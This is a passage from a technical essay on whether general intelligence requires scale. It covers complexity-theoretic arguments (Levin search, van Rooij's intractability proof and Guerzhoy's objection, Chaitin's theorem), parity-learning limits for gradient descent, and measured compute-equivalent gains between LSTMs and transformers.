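where t(x) is that program's time limit on input x, and c and d don't depend on x. On large enough inputs, Hutter's algorithm is usually at most about five times slower than the best provable program, even if nobody has thought of that program yet. He also proved that a single program can be close to the shortest provable solution and, for large inputs, close to the fastest. So in theory a system doesn't have to be longer to be faster.

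But c is roughly 40 × 2^(m+1) × m², where m is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, c is larger than 10^300. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous".

These algorithms show that program length alone is a poor measure of scale for any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Levin search takes perhaps a page of code and, given enough time, solves every such problem that has a solution. The claim that every method needs a long program, however long it runs, is therefore false for these problems. General intelligence isn't one of them, because nobody has a quick and reliable test for it, and Hutter says that for poorly specified problems his theorem "does not help at all".

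### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Finding a short program can take an infeasible amount of computation, and perhaps every method of finding a human-like program does. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove this for learning from examples of human behaviour.

Their proof depends on the difference between solving a problem and checking an answer. Computer scientists call a method quick if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose answers it can check quickly. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where a finished grid is easy to check but finding it seems to require trying many possibilities. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything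 in NP. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, in which case no quick method solves every case of an NP-hard problem. Nobody had proved that P and NP are different by June 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) discussed whether AI might change that.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. Dr. Ingenia can collect as many error-free examples as time allows, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Any learning method is allowed, including ones not yet invented. The program can be at most K bits long, and a string of n bits describes each situation.

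To succeed, the method needs only a non-negligible chance of producing a program that does something human-like non-negligibly more often than random choice would. "Non-negligible" means at least 1/n^d, where n is the length of a situation in bits and d is a fixed constant. If situations are 1,000 bits long and d = 2, an advantage of one in a million over random choice is enough.

The proof compares this task with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always gets the label right, or no program of at most k bits beats a coin flip by more than a minute margin, which could be about 3 × 10^-10 for strings of 1,000 bits. The solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. The argument then goes as follows:

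1. Suppose that some method M accomplishes Dr. Ingenia's task quickly.
2. Take any case of the puzzle. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set the size limit K equal to k.
3. Run M on the examples, and measure how often the resulting program is right on new ones. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, M has a fair chance on each run of finding one that clearly beats a coin flip, so the best of many runs almost certainly does. If there is no good program of that size, M can't find one.
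5. The score of the best program therefore solves the puzzle quickly. Hirahara's theorem rules this out, so M can't exist.

Measuring the score is cheap. A few million new examples are enough to detect an advantage of one in a thousand.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They regard systems that seem human as "decoys" that fail rigorous tests.

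If the theorem is sound, it counts against large systems as much as small ones, because K can be any size and more computing power hardly helps. If the compute needed doubled with every extra bit in the description of a situation, for instance, a thousand times more compute would allow only about ten more bits. The theorem doesn't rule out a compact general intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a human-like program exists, and allow that it may run quickly. They argue only that no one could find it in a realistic time by learning from examples.

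### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof uses one symbol for two different things. In the task description, it stands for the pattern of human behaviour that the examples come from, but in the proof it stands for any pattern whose examples a computer can generate quickly. Step 2 gives M the puzzle's examples, which have nothing to do with people. A method that learns well from human behaviour might learn nothing from them, and then the score in step 5 wouldn't solve the puzzle.

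If M has to succeed on every pattern, the proof works, but it shows only that no quick method can learn everything. Guerzhoy traces that result to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. *The subset parity learning problem* gives the example that, under standard assumptions, no quick method can learn an arbitrary secret circuit from its inputs and outputs.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out learning tasks that are known to be feasible. The proof does not depend on the behaviour being human, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "the right label for a photograph in ImageNet" and conclude that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same argument would apply to separating images with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones, which takes a few lines of code.

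A problem that is hard in general can be easy in the case that matters. For example, deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula is NP-hard in general, but it is easy if the formula is a list of conditions that each involve only two variables. A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

Van Rooij and colleagues consider only patterns that a computer can generate quickly, and Guerzhoy says they treat this restriction as significant. He replies that it excludes very little. It still allows a pattern in which people respond to everything with ungrammatical strings, or with the output of a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to be unpredictable.

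As a possible repair, he also considers that people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, so some of what they do may be as hard to learn as an arbitrary program. But learning may be easier if the data include the intermediate steps that people write down. If the data leave them out, the problem may be unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. The procedures people actually follow may also be close to ones already published as code.

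Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour can't be learned. A valid proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, seem to learn natural images easily because their design suits such images. A method whose bias suits human behaviour might succeed even if an unbiased search would fail.

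His objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. Another problem is that the proof sets a low standard for success, which today's language models appear to meet. They usually write things a person might write, which a random string of letters almost never is. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that the models' resemblance to people disappears under rigorous tests, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still do far better than chance.

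The proof also depends on the size limit. Step 2 sets K equal to k, and in the hopeless case the puzzle rules out only programs of up to k bits. A learner that could return a much longer program might beat a coin flip in both cases, so its score wouldn't show which case holds. The proof therefore doesn't cover learners that can return programs much longer than the shortest good one. Gwern argues that networks have to be large because spare capacity during training makes good solutions easier to find. If he is right, van Rooij and colleagues have left out the situation that matters most to advocates of scaling.

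Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model that people can produce will capture. If they are right, no amount of scale is enough, and both the current-methods claim and the any-method claim are vacuously true.

### What nobody can prove about program length

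A theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin limits our ability to prove that a particular object needs a long program. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. For every consistent formal system that can express statements about programs, there is a number L such that the system can't prove, of any particular string, that its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs it) is greater than L.

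To see why, suppose a program searches through all the system's proofs until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above 20,000 bits, then prints that string. Suppose also that the program takes 10,000 bits, plus a few dozen to specify the number 20,000. If it found such a proof, a program of little more than 10,000 bits would have printed a string that supposedly needs more than 20,000. So a consistent system contains no such proof.

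Nearly all long strings need a program of more than 20,000 bits to generate them. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits but fewer than 2^20,001 programs of up to 20,000 bits, so only a tiny fraction of the strings can have such a short program. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly doesn't have one, but nobody can prove this of any particular record. Nor could anybody prove that a fixed collection of facts, such as those in Wikipedia, needs a long program, since a short one might happen to generate them all.

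Legg applied Chaitin's method to predictors. He showed that for every n above a certain size, some predictors can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, but no proof in the formal system can identify one of them. He put that size at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

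Chaitin's theorem also limits what anybody could prove about general intelligence, if the target is a fixed test that a computer can mark. Suppose a large transformer passes the test. A formal system can in principle prove this, because running and marking the test is a finite computation. Now suppose somebody also proves that every program that passes is at least a million bits long. A short program that printed the transformer's code and parameters could also run them, and would then be a short program that passes. The two proofs would therefore show that the transformer has a complexity of at least about a million bits. Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof if L is well below a million. So once any system has passed the test, nobody can prove a large minimum program length for passing it.

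Legg could prove a large minimum program length because he required a predictor to learn every sequence up to complexity n, rather than pass a finite test. No amount of testing can show that a predictor meets this requirement, and for large n no proof can either.

A time limit on programs removes the obstacle in principle, because one could run every short program for the permitted time and see whether any passes. But there are 2^1,000,000 possible programs of a million bits, so nobody could run them all. A practical proof would have to rule them all out without running each one.

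### Why proofs about running time are rare

Theorists can construct artificial problems that provably take a very long time to solve, using tricks similar to the one Legg used against his predictors. But for most problems people want to solve, they have proved little more than that a program needs enough time to read its input.

Hutter's example is multiplying two square grids of numbers with n rows each. The standard method takes n²(2n − 1) operations, or about 2 billion for n = 1,000. A faster method takes a number proportional to n^2.81. When Hutter wrote, nobody knew whether any method needed only about n² log n, which would be roughly 10 million if the constants were small. Any method must at least read the two grids, which takes 2 million steps, a thousandth of what the standard method takes. Most of a neural network's computation is this kind of multiplication. Blum's speed-up theorem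 shows that some problems have no fastest algorithm, only an endless series of faster and faster programs, each longer than the last.

Proofs that learning is hard usually assume something unproven, such as that P and NP are different. Even with that assumption, basing the hardness of learning on NP-hardness has been "a key challenge for decades", according to Hirahara and Nanashima in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*. In another paper, they prove that an efficient form of inductive inference, the kind of learning that Solomonoff idealised, is possible if NP problems are easy on average. A proof that efficient learning of this kind is impossible would therefore also show that NP problems are hard on average, which is a stronger result than P and NP being different.

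These results also describe how the computation required grows with problem size, but not how much a problem of fixed size needs. Even a proof that P and NP are different therefore wouldn't by itself show that general intelligence takes more than 10^25 FLOP.

### How far the results apply to general intelligence

Legg and Hutter proposed one of the few definitions of intelligence precise enough to prove theorems about. As *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes it, universal intelligence is a system's expected performance over a very wide range of environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Legg's theorem applies here because every agent fails in some environments. But an agent might fail only in complex environments, which each have very little weight, so the theorem doesn't imply that a high score requires a long program. The score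 also depends on the weights, which Legg and Hutter justify by Occam's razor, and the same work rejects that justification.

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI is closer to what most people mean by the term, but harder to use in a proof. If the test questions are fixed in advance, a program can pass with a table of answers, which needs little memory and almost no compute. To rule out such a table, the examiner has to keep asking new questions. A theorem would then need a mathematical description of where the questions come from. The definition lacks one, and Guerzhoy found the same gap in the definition of human-like behaviour.

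The claim that general intelligence needs scale under any method is much easier to refute than to prove. One compact system that handled a wide range of new tasks would refute it. People could argue about whether the system was generally intelligent, but they could measure its parameters and training compute. They wouldn't need to understand why it worked or prove that it always would. A proof of the claim would need an exact definition of general intelligence and a way to rule out every possible program. Chaitin's theorem is an obstacle to such a proof for program length, and the methods needed for running time don't exist.

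The lack of a proof is only weak evidence against the claim. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, also without a proof. But they base this on decades of failed attempts to find fast algorithms for precisely stated problems, and nobody has yet stated the problem of general intelligence that precisely.

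## A limit that binds gradient descent: the parity problem

Theorists can rarely prove how much computation a problem requires for every possible learner, but they can prove limits on learners that use data in a particular way. The standard example is the parity problem. A short program based on school algebra solves it almost at once, while a method that uses only rough averages of the data needs about as much work as trying every possible answer. Gradient descent, as engineers normally use it, is close to being such a method.

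### Solving it with algebra

Each example in the parity problem is a string of n random bits with a label. The label is 1 if a fixed, hidden set of k positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to work out from the examples which positions matter. Researchers call the problem sparse parity when k is much smaller than n.

Suppose the strings have three bits, and the learner sees 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. Adding two examples and their labels bit by bit, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, always gives another correct example. The first and third add up to 001 with label 1, so the third position is one of the chosen ones. The second and third add up to 100 with label 1, so the first position is also chosen. The second position isn't chosen, because 110 would then have label 0.

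Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations, does this for strings of any length. There is one unknown for each position, and every example is an equation. With n = 50 and k = 6, 60 examples leave only about one chance in a thousand that some position remains undetermined. The number of single-bit operations grows as n³ and is about 125,000 here. A phone can do that in well under a millisecond, and the method doesn't need k as an input.

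There are 15.9 million ways to choose 6 positions out of 50. A label carries at most one bit of information, so no method can reliably identify the right set from fewer than 24 examples. A learner could also test every set in turn, rejecting each wrong one after two examples on average. This search takes roughly 190 million bit operations, about 1,500 times as many as the algebra. The gap depends heavily on k.

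| Bits in each string (n) | Chosen positions (k) | Bit operations for elimination | Possible sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 125,000 | 19,600 |
| 50 | 6 | 125,000 | 15.9 million |
| 100 | 10 | 1 million | 1.7 × 10^13 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 billion | 3.4 × 10^41 |

With three chosen positions out of 50, testing every possible set of three is about as quick as elimination. With 20 out of 1,000, elimination still takes only about a second, but testing every possible set of 20 would take more operations than 10^15 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

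### Why averages reveal so little

In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, Kearns (1998) studied learners that never see individual examples. Such a learner can ask any yes-or-no question about an example and its label, such as whether the label equals the first bit, and receives the proportion of all examples for which the answer is yes, within some permitted error. Kearns showed that such learners cope well with wrong labels and can learn practically every kind of pattern that computers were then known to learn efficiently, with the notable exception of parity.

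Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings. A learner that has guessed only five of the six positions correctly therefore predicts the labels no better than a coin flip, and the same is true of one that has guessed all six wrongly. A learner's accuracy doesn't improve until it has all six right.

Kearns proved that cleverer questions don't help. If a parity is picked at random, the labels of any two different strings (apart from the string of all zeros) are independent of each other. An average over all 2^n strings therefore varies little between parities, with a variance of at most 1/2^(n+2). For n = 50, the typical difference is about 1.5 × 10^-8. If the permitted error is larger than that, a learner can infer almost nothing from an answer about which parity produced the data. The proof doesn't rely on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption, because the answers lack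 the information needed to identify the parity.

For sparse parity, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, give the minimum as

T / τ² ≥ c·n^k

where T is the number of questions, τ is the permitted error and c doesn't depend on n. The number of possible sets also grows as n^k when k is fixed. Each answer can separate at most about 1/τ² sets from the rest. With an error of 0.1 that is 100 sets, so 15.9 million sets take around 159,000 questions. With an error of 0.01 the learner needs only about 1,600 questions, but estimating each answer that precisely takes about 10,000 examples instead of 100. If every question uses new examples, both routes consume about 16 million of them, compared with 60 for elimination.

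A gradient is also an average, taken over a batch of examples, so a limited batch leaves some sampling error. When the gradients are not accurate enough, gradient descent is subject to the same lower bound as any other statistical query method.

### Experiments with neural networks

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) applied this reasoning to gradients in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. They proved that the variance of the gradient across randomly chosen parities of any size is at most G²/2^n, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. The bound holds for every architecture, including deeper and wider networks. They also trained a network with ten hidden units for each input bit, more than enough to represent any parity. Its accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits it did no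 better than chance within a reasonable time. Elimination needs about 27,000 bit operations for strings of that length.

Learning parity can be hard even without bad local minima, which are points where no small change lowers the loss although much better solutions exist elsewhere. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a type of model that can represent parity and has no such minima. A downhill path therefore exists, but progress from a half-learned state can still be very difficult.

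Barak and colleagues tested the sparse version, which is easier. They trained networks on a stream of new examples with n of 10, 20 or 30 and k of 2, 3 or 4. They tried 15 network designs, some with a single artificial neuron, and varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024 examples. They also tried four learning rates, which set the size of each step. For every combination of design, problem and batch size, at least one learning rate brought five or more of 25 runs to 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps. A simplified transformer also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 examples and the Adam optimiser. The number of steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent that rose in proportion to k, as the theory predicts, and it grew faster still for longer strings. So ordinary networks can find a small hidden set, but the computation they need grows much as it does for exhaustive search.

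Their analysis of a single neuron explains why learning takes so many examples. At the start of training, the average gradient is slightly larger for the chosen positions than for the others. For strings of 51 bits with six chosen positions, their formula gives about 7 × 10^-5 for a chosen position and 8 × 10^-6 for any other. Detecting such a small difference despite the random variation between examples takes roughly 100 million examples.

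Accuracy stays at chance level for most of training and then suddenly jumps, but the weights on the chosen positions grow steadily from early on. Schaeffer and colleagues traced jumps in language models' arithmetic to how the answers were scored. In the parity experiments, however, the jump also appears in the loss, and only measurements inside the network reveal the earlier progress. A smooth scaling curve therefore doesn't rule out hidden progress.

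Making the network bigger helped very little. Barak and colleagues varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 3 million on three problems with k = 3, with 1,000 runs for each setting. Training time levelled off, whereas if training were a random search, a network with 1,000 times as many units should finish about 1,000 times sooner.

A large enough network can make up for imprecise gradients if someone designs its weights for the purpose. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) includes a construction that identifies any sparse parity from a single rough gradient. For n = 50 and k = 6, it needs about 12.7 million hidden units because it contains a detector for every set of five positions. A single neuron can also identify the parity from one gradient if that gradient is precise enough.

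### Labels with errors

Gaussian elimination works only if the labels are right. If 10 per cent of them are wrong, the chance that 50 equations are all correct is 0.9^50, or about half a per cent. A learner can keep drawing new sets of 50 until it finds one with no errors. For strings of 1,000 bits, the chance of drawing such a set is about 10^-46, so redrawing is impractical.

Noise in the labels affects averages much less. Barak and colleagues trained networks to learn the parity of three chosen positions in strings of 50 bits, and the networks still succeeded when up to 49 per cent of the labels were flipped at random. At that rate every average shrinks to 2 per cent of its original size, so the learner needs about 2,500 times as many examples to detect it. The networks' success despite this noise also suggests that they weren't carrying out Gaussian elimination.

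According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), every known algorithm for noisy sparse parity takes time of about n raised to some multiple of k, and theorists conjecture that none can do better. Several cryptographic schemes rely on versions of this conjecture. If it is true, the large gap between gradient descent and the best possible method mostly closes once the labels contain errors. The remaining gap could still matter in practice, because a smaller multiple of k greatly reduces the running time. For example, 1,000^16 is a trillion times smaller than 1,000^20.

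In some narrow cases the gap provably remains when the data contain errors. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) gives an algorithm for noisy parity that is slightly faster than exponential. When the parity can depend only on about the first log n × log log n bits of an n-bit string, this algorithm is efficient and no statistical query method is. Jackson, in *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries*, found a group of parities for which one noise-tolerant algorithm takes less time than any method based on statistical queries, once the problem is large enough.

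Most data about the world contain errors, so the noisy version of the parity problem is probably the better model of learning from them. The clean version is closer to mathematics and computer code, where a checker can confirm each answer.

### Networks built to imitate other algorithms

The limit depends on averaging. Stochastic gradient descent usually averages over a batch of examples, but it can also update the parameters after every single example. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that if any efficient algorithm can learn a problem from examples, some neural network of manageable size can learn it almost as accurately with single-example updates. Somebody has to choose starting weights that make the network work like a computer. Each update then stores information about one example, and the network runs the algorithm, which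 could be Gaussian elimination. The starting weights don't depend on which positions determine the parity, and the construction tolerates a little noise in the updates.

The same paper has the opposite result for gradients averaged over all the data. If the network is of manageable size and the updates contain a tiny amount of noise, gradient descent fails on parity for all large enough n, even with up to 2^(n/10) steps, or about 10^30 steps for n = 1,000. Abbe and Sandon attribute the difference to averaging, which mixes together details that the learner could combine if it processed examples one at a time.

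It therefore matters a great deal what counts as "today's methods." If the claim about today's methods covers everything that gradient descent could train from any starting weights, it covers networks that imitate every efficient learner. The theorem is about neural networks in general, so extending it to transformers would take a further argument. The gap between today's methods and all methods would then be no larger than the overhead of the imitation, which might still be large. But nobody trains networks this way, since putting an algorithm into the starting weights amounts to writing the program by hand. Engineers start from random weights and average over batches, and the claim is more informative if it refers to that practice.

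For random starting weights, the limit has not been fully proved. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training fails on problems like parity even when it uses one example at a time and no added noise. For sparse parity, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a similar conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks of limited size need about n^(k−1) steps, which is roughly 300 million for n = 50 and k = 6, ignoring constant factors. Theorists have proved this only under particular assumptions, such as noise in the gradients. Experiments fit the conjecture, but they cover only small problems.

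### Training on the intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier if the training data include worked solutions. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that writes down partial results before it answers. If the chosen set has eight positions, the transformer can combine them in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two, which takes seven steps. With 50-bit strings, each step has to pick out one pair from at most 1,540, whereas there are 537 million ways to choose eight positions at once.

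They first proved that without the intermediate results, no method that relies on slightly inaccurate gradients can learn parity in a manageable number of steps when k grows in proportion to n. This holds for any model that processes each example separately. The transformer learns any parity in a single update if the training loss also scores the intermediate results and the model receives the correct earlier results at each step. If it has to generate the earlier results itself, the number of updates grows only logarithmically, provided it can use additional data to check its own steps.

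Kim and Suzuki's transformer is simpler than a real one. Its attention depends only on position, and they fixed the rest of the layer to compute the parity of two bits, so training only has to find which two positions to attend to. Wies and colleagues had already shown that recurrent networks can also learn parity efficiently with the same kind of help.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found something similar with images. Each example was a group of k small pictures, each of a sloping line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped one way. They trained one set of networks on the label alone for 20,000 steps, and a second set on the label and the slope of every line for only 2,500 steps. The second set did better, and its advantage grew rapidly with k. At larger k, the networks trained on the label alone made no progress.

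Partial help also reduces the number of examples needed. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, revealing one of three chosen bits leaves a parity of two, which a network can learn from a number of examples roughly proportional to the string's length.

Whoever writes the intermediate steps must already know the hidden set. But people have written out many calculations, proofs and explanations, and language models train on them. The compute that gradient descent needs for a task therefore depends partly on how much of the solution the training data include. Better data could lower the minimum scale for transformers without any change of method.

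### What an artificial problem can show

Parity is a clear case in which one method needs far fewer resources than another. For storing unrelated facts, the best possible method could beat transformers by a factor of only about four or five. For clean parity, the factor grows without limit as n and k increase. So the fact that transformers are so good at learning does not by itself show that they are close to the best possible method.

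General intelligence may not involve such a gap. The parity problem is hard for gradient descent because a partly correct answer predicts no better than guessing, and most things people want a system to learn aren't like that. A language model that has learned only which words are common already predicts better than one that guesses at random. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) suggests that real problems often have structure that makes them much easier to learn than the worst case. Kearns's finding that nearly everything then known to be efficiently learnable can be learned from averages also suggests that parity is unusual. Barak and colleagues leave open how much language and programming involve searches like the one for the hidden set.

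The comparison also favours Gaussian elimination because the method was designed for linear equations. A general learner would first have to find out that the labels follow such equations, and the 125,000 operations don't include that step.

A large language model can sometimes avoid the limit. If it recognises the problem, it can write a Gaussian elimination program and run it on the 60 examples instead of finding the hidden set by gradient descent. It can do this because its training text describes the method many times. For a hidden pattern of the same kind that nobody has yet described, neither the worked steps nor the program would be in its training data.

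## Experiments that compare architectures at several scales

Parity is an artificial problem, and nobody knows the best possible method for ordinary text. But researchers can train networks of different designs on the same text, each at several sizes, and work out how much compute each design needs to reach the same loss. The differences range from a few per cent to a factor of several hundred, and the largest depend on the scale at which the designs are compared.

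### Compute-equivalent gain as a function

Gundlach and colleagues define compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), although people usually quote it as a single number. The new method needs compute C/f(C) to match what the old one does with C. If f(10^18) is 20, for example, the new method needs 5 × 10^16 FLOP to match what the old one does with 10^18.

If f is the same at every scale, one small experiment is enough to measure it. If f rises with C, a small experiment understates what the method is worth to a large developer. f can also fall with C. For example, Forethought cites a study which found that filtering the training data helps at small scale, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. f is undefined if the old method's loss levels off above the loss that the new one reaches, because no amount of compute would close the gap.

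When both methods follow the power law from the scaling-law formula and share the same floor, setting their losses equal gives

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₂) · C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

where a₁ and b₁ are the old method's constants and a₂ and b₂ are the new one's. If the exponents b₁ and b₂ are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. Much of this research is therefore about whether a new design changes the exponent or only the multiplier. Some researchers report the same comparison as the share of compute saved, which is 1 − 1/f. *SMELT* (2026), which fits scaling laws for a variant of the mixture-of-experts transformer, does this, so a twofold gain appears there as 50 per cent.

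### From the LSTM to the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers on the same web text. Their LSTM had a single recurrent layer and followed a strong recipe from 2017, the year the transformer appeared. They varied the width of the networks to get transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

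The main danger in such a comparison is that one side is badly tuned. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, using 5 per cent of a normal training budget for each trial, and then fitted a formula that predicts the best learning rate from the size of the model. They also checked choices that might have handicapped the LSTM. Adding a second layer made it worse at every size. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, raised a small LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5, so they left it out.

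After subtracting a floor of 1.9 from the loss, they fitted a power law to the best runs above 10^16 FLOP. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At those exponents, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the transformer and 31,000 times as much for the LSTM.

The transformer's gain is 7.9 at a loss 3.4 above the floor and 29 at the stricter level of 2.5 above the floor. It is about 77 when extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2017.

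All three figures come from the fitted curves. Individual training runs give a gain of 5.9 at the easier level, not 7.9. The 29-fold figure probably extrapolates the LSTM's curve some way beyond its data. The curve reaches the stricter level at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, but the largest LSTM run used around 10^17, by the usual count of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The models are also very weak. The stricter level plus the floor is a total loss of 4.4, which means that the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 1 per cent.

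The gain also depends on whether one starts from the LSTM's compute or the transformer's. On the fitted curves, a transformer can match an LSTM that used 10^20 FLOP with about a ninetieth of the compute. But an LSTM would need about 540 times as much compute to match a transformer that used 10^20 FLOP, because the transformer reaches a much lower loss with that compute. Gundlach and colleagues' figures for large scales appear to start from the transformer's compute, which makes them larger than if they started from the LSTM's.

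The gap may also partly reflect unequal research effort. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They concede that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the LSTM's exponent. Better settings have narrowed a similar gap between optimisers. Researchers long thought that plain stochastic gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training transformers, but later work found settings at which the difference was very small.

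### Smaller changes to the transformer

Most improvements since 2017 have brought much smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time. The current activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer, gave a factor of 1.17. The current method of encoding each token's position in the text gave 1.44, and the optimiser AdamW gave 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent. The largest single gain, 1.87, came from rescaling each block's input instead of its output. Changing the schedule for lowering the learning rate made less than 5 per cent difference.

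These gains do not multiply. Multiplying the separately measured gains from replacing four older transformer components with modern ones gives 3.55, but making all four changes together brought a gain of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. Multiplying published gains will therefore overestimate progress.

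The gain from all four components together also hardly changes with scale. The exponent is 0.089 for the older transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. If that difference is real, the gain grows by about 10 per cent each time compute goes up tenfold, whereas the gain from replacing the LSTM grows by about 90 per cent.

### Splitting compute between parameters and data

Researchers corrected their advice on how to spend training compute without introducing a new architecture. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase parameters and data about equally,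 and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. Later researchers traced the earlier advice partly to the small size of Kaplan's models.

Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann's fitted formula as correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They then calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. The formula gives a gain of about 1 at 10^19 FLOP, where the two rules are equally good, about 3.4 at 10^22 and nearly 18 at 10^24, so the gain too depends strongly on scale.

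For GPT-3's compute budget, Hoffmann's formula recommends about 24 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, and 2.1 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion. Such a model would have matched GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute. Following Kaplan's rule exactly would have meant about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and would have used 11 times as much compute as necessary. So OpenAI didn't fully follow Kaplan's rule, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that nobody knows which rule many developers used. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate that the correction improved compute efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of their time.

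### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM for a training run at 2023 compute levels, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Switching to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7 and everything else for about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, the first two factors make up 88 per cent of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

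Extrapolation accounts for most of the 3,360, because 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is about 100,000 times the compute of the largest runs in the experiment. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent either way, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total in each case.

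Ho and colleagues had estimated a larger gain, about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, from published results for more than 200 language models. Their preferred statistical model assumes that all designs share the same exponents. Versions that let the exponents differ fitted the data nearly as well, so we can't tell from the published results alone whether they do. The controlled experiments, though small, are better evidence on that point.

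### Older comparisons of exponents

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used about 50 years of GPU time at Baidu to measure how error falls as training data grow. On text, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, another recurrent design, had nearly identical exponents of about 0.066, meaning that their error fell at nearly the same rate. Two quite different speech recognisers also shared an exponent, of about 0.3. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures lower the curve but don't make it steeper, so researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones.

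These experiments didn't include any transformers, and the exponents describe scaling with data, not compute. Two designs with the same data exponent can have different compute exponents if one has to grow faster in size as the data increases. The size of the best two-layer LSTM grew roughly as the 0.69 power of the data, while the size of the best four-layer LSTM grew as the 0.78 power. If compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, their compute exponents are 0.039 and 0.037. The difference is small, but it shows that equal data exponents don't guarantee a constant compute-equivalent gain.

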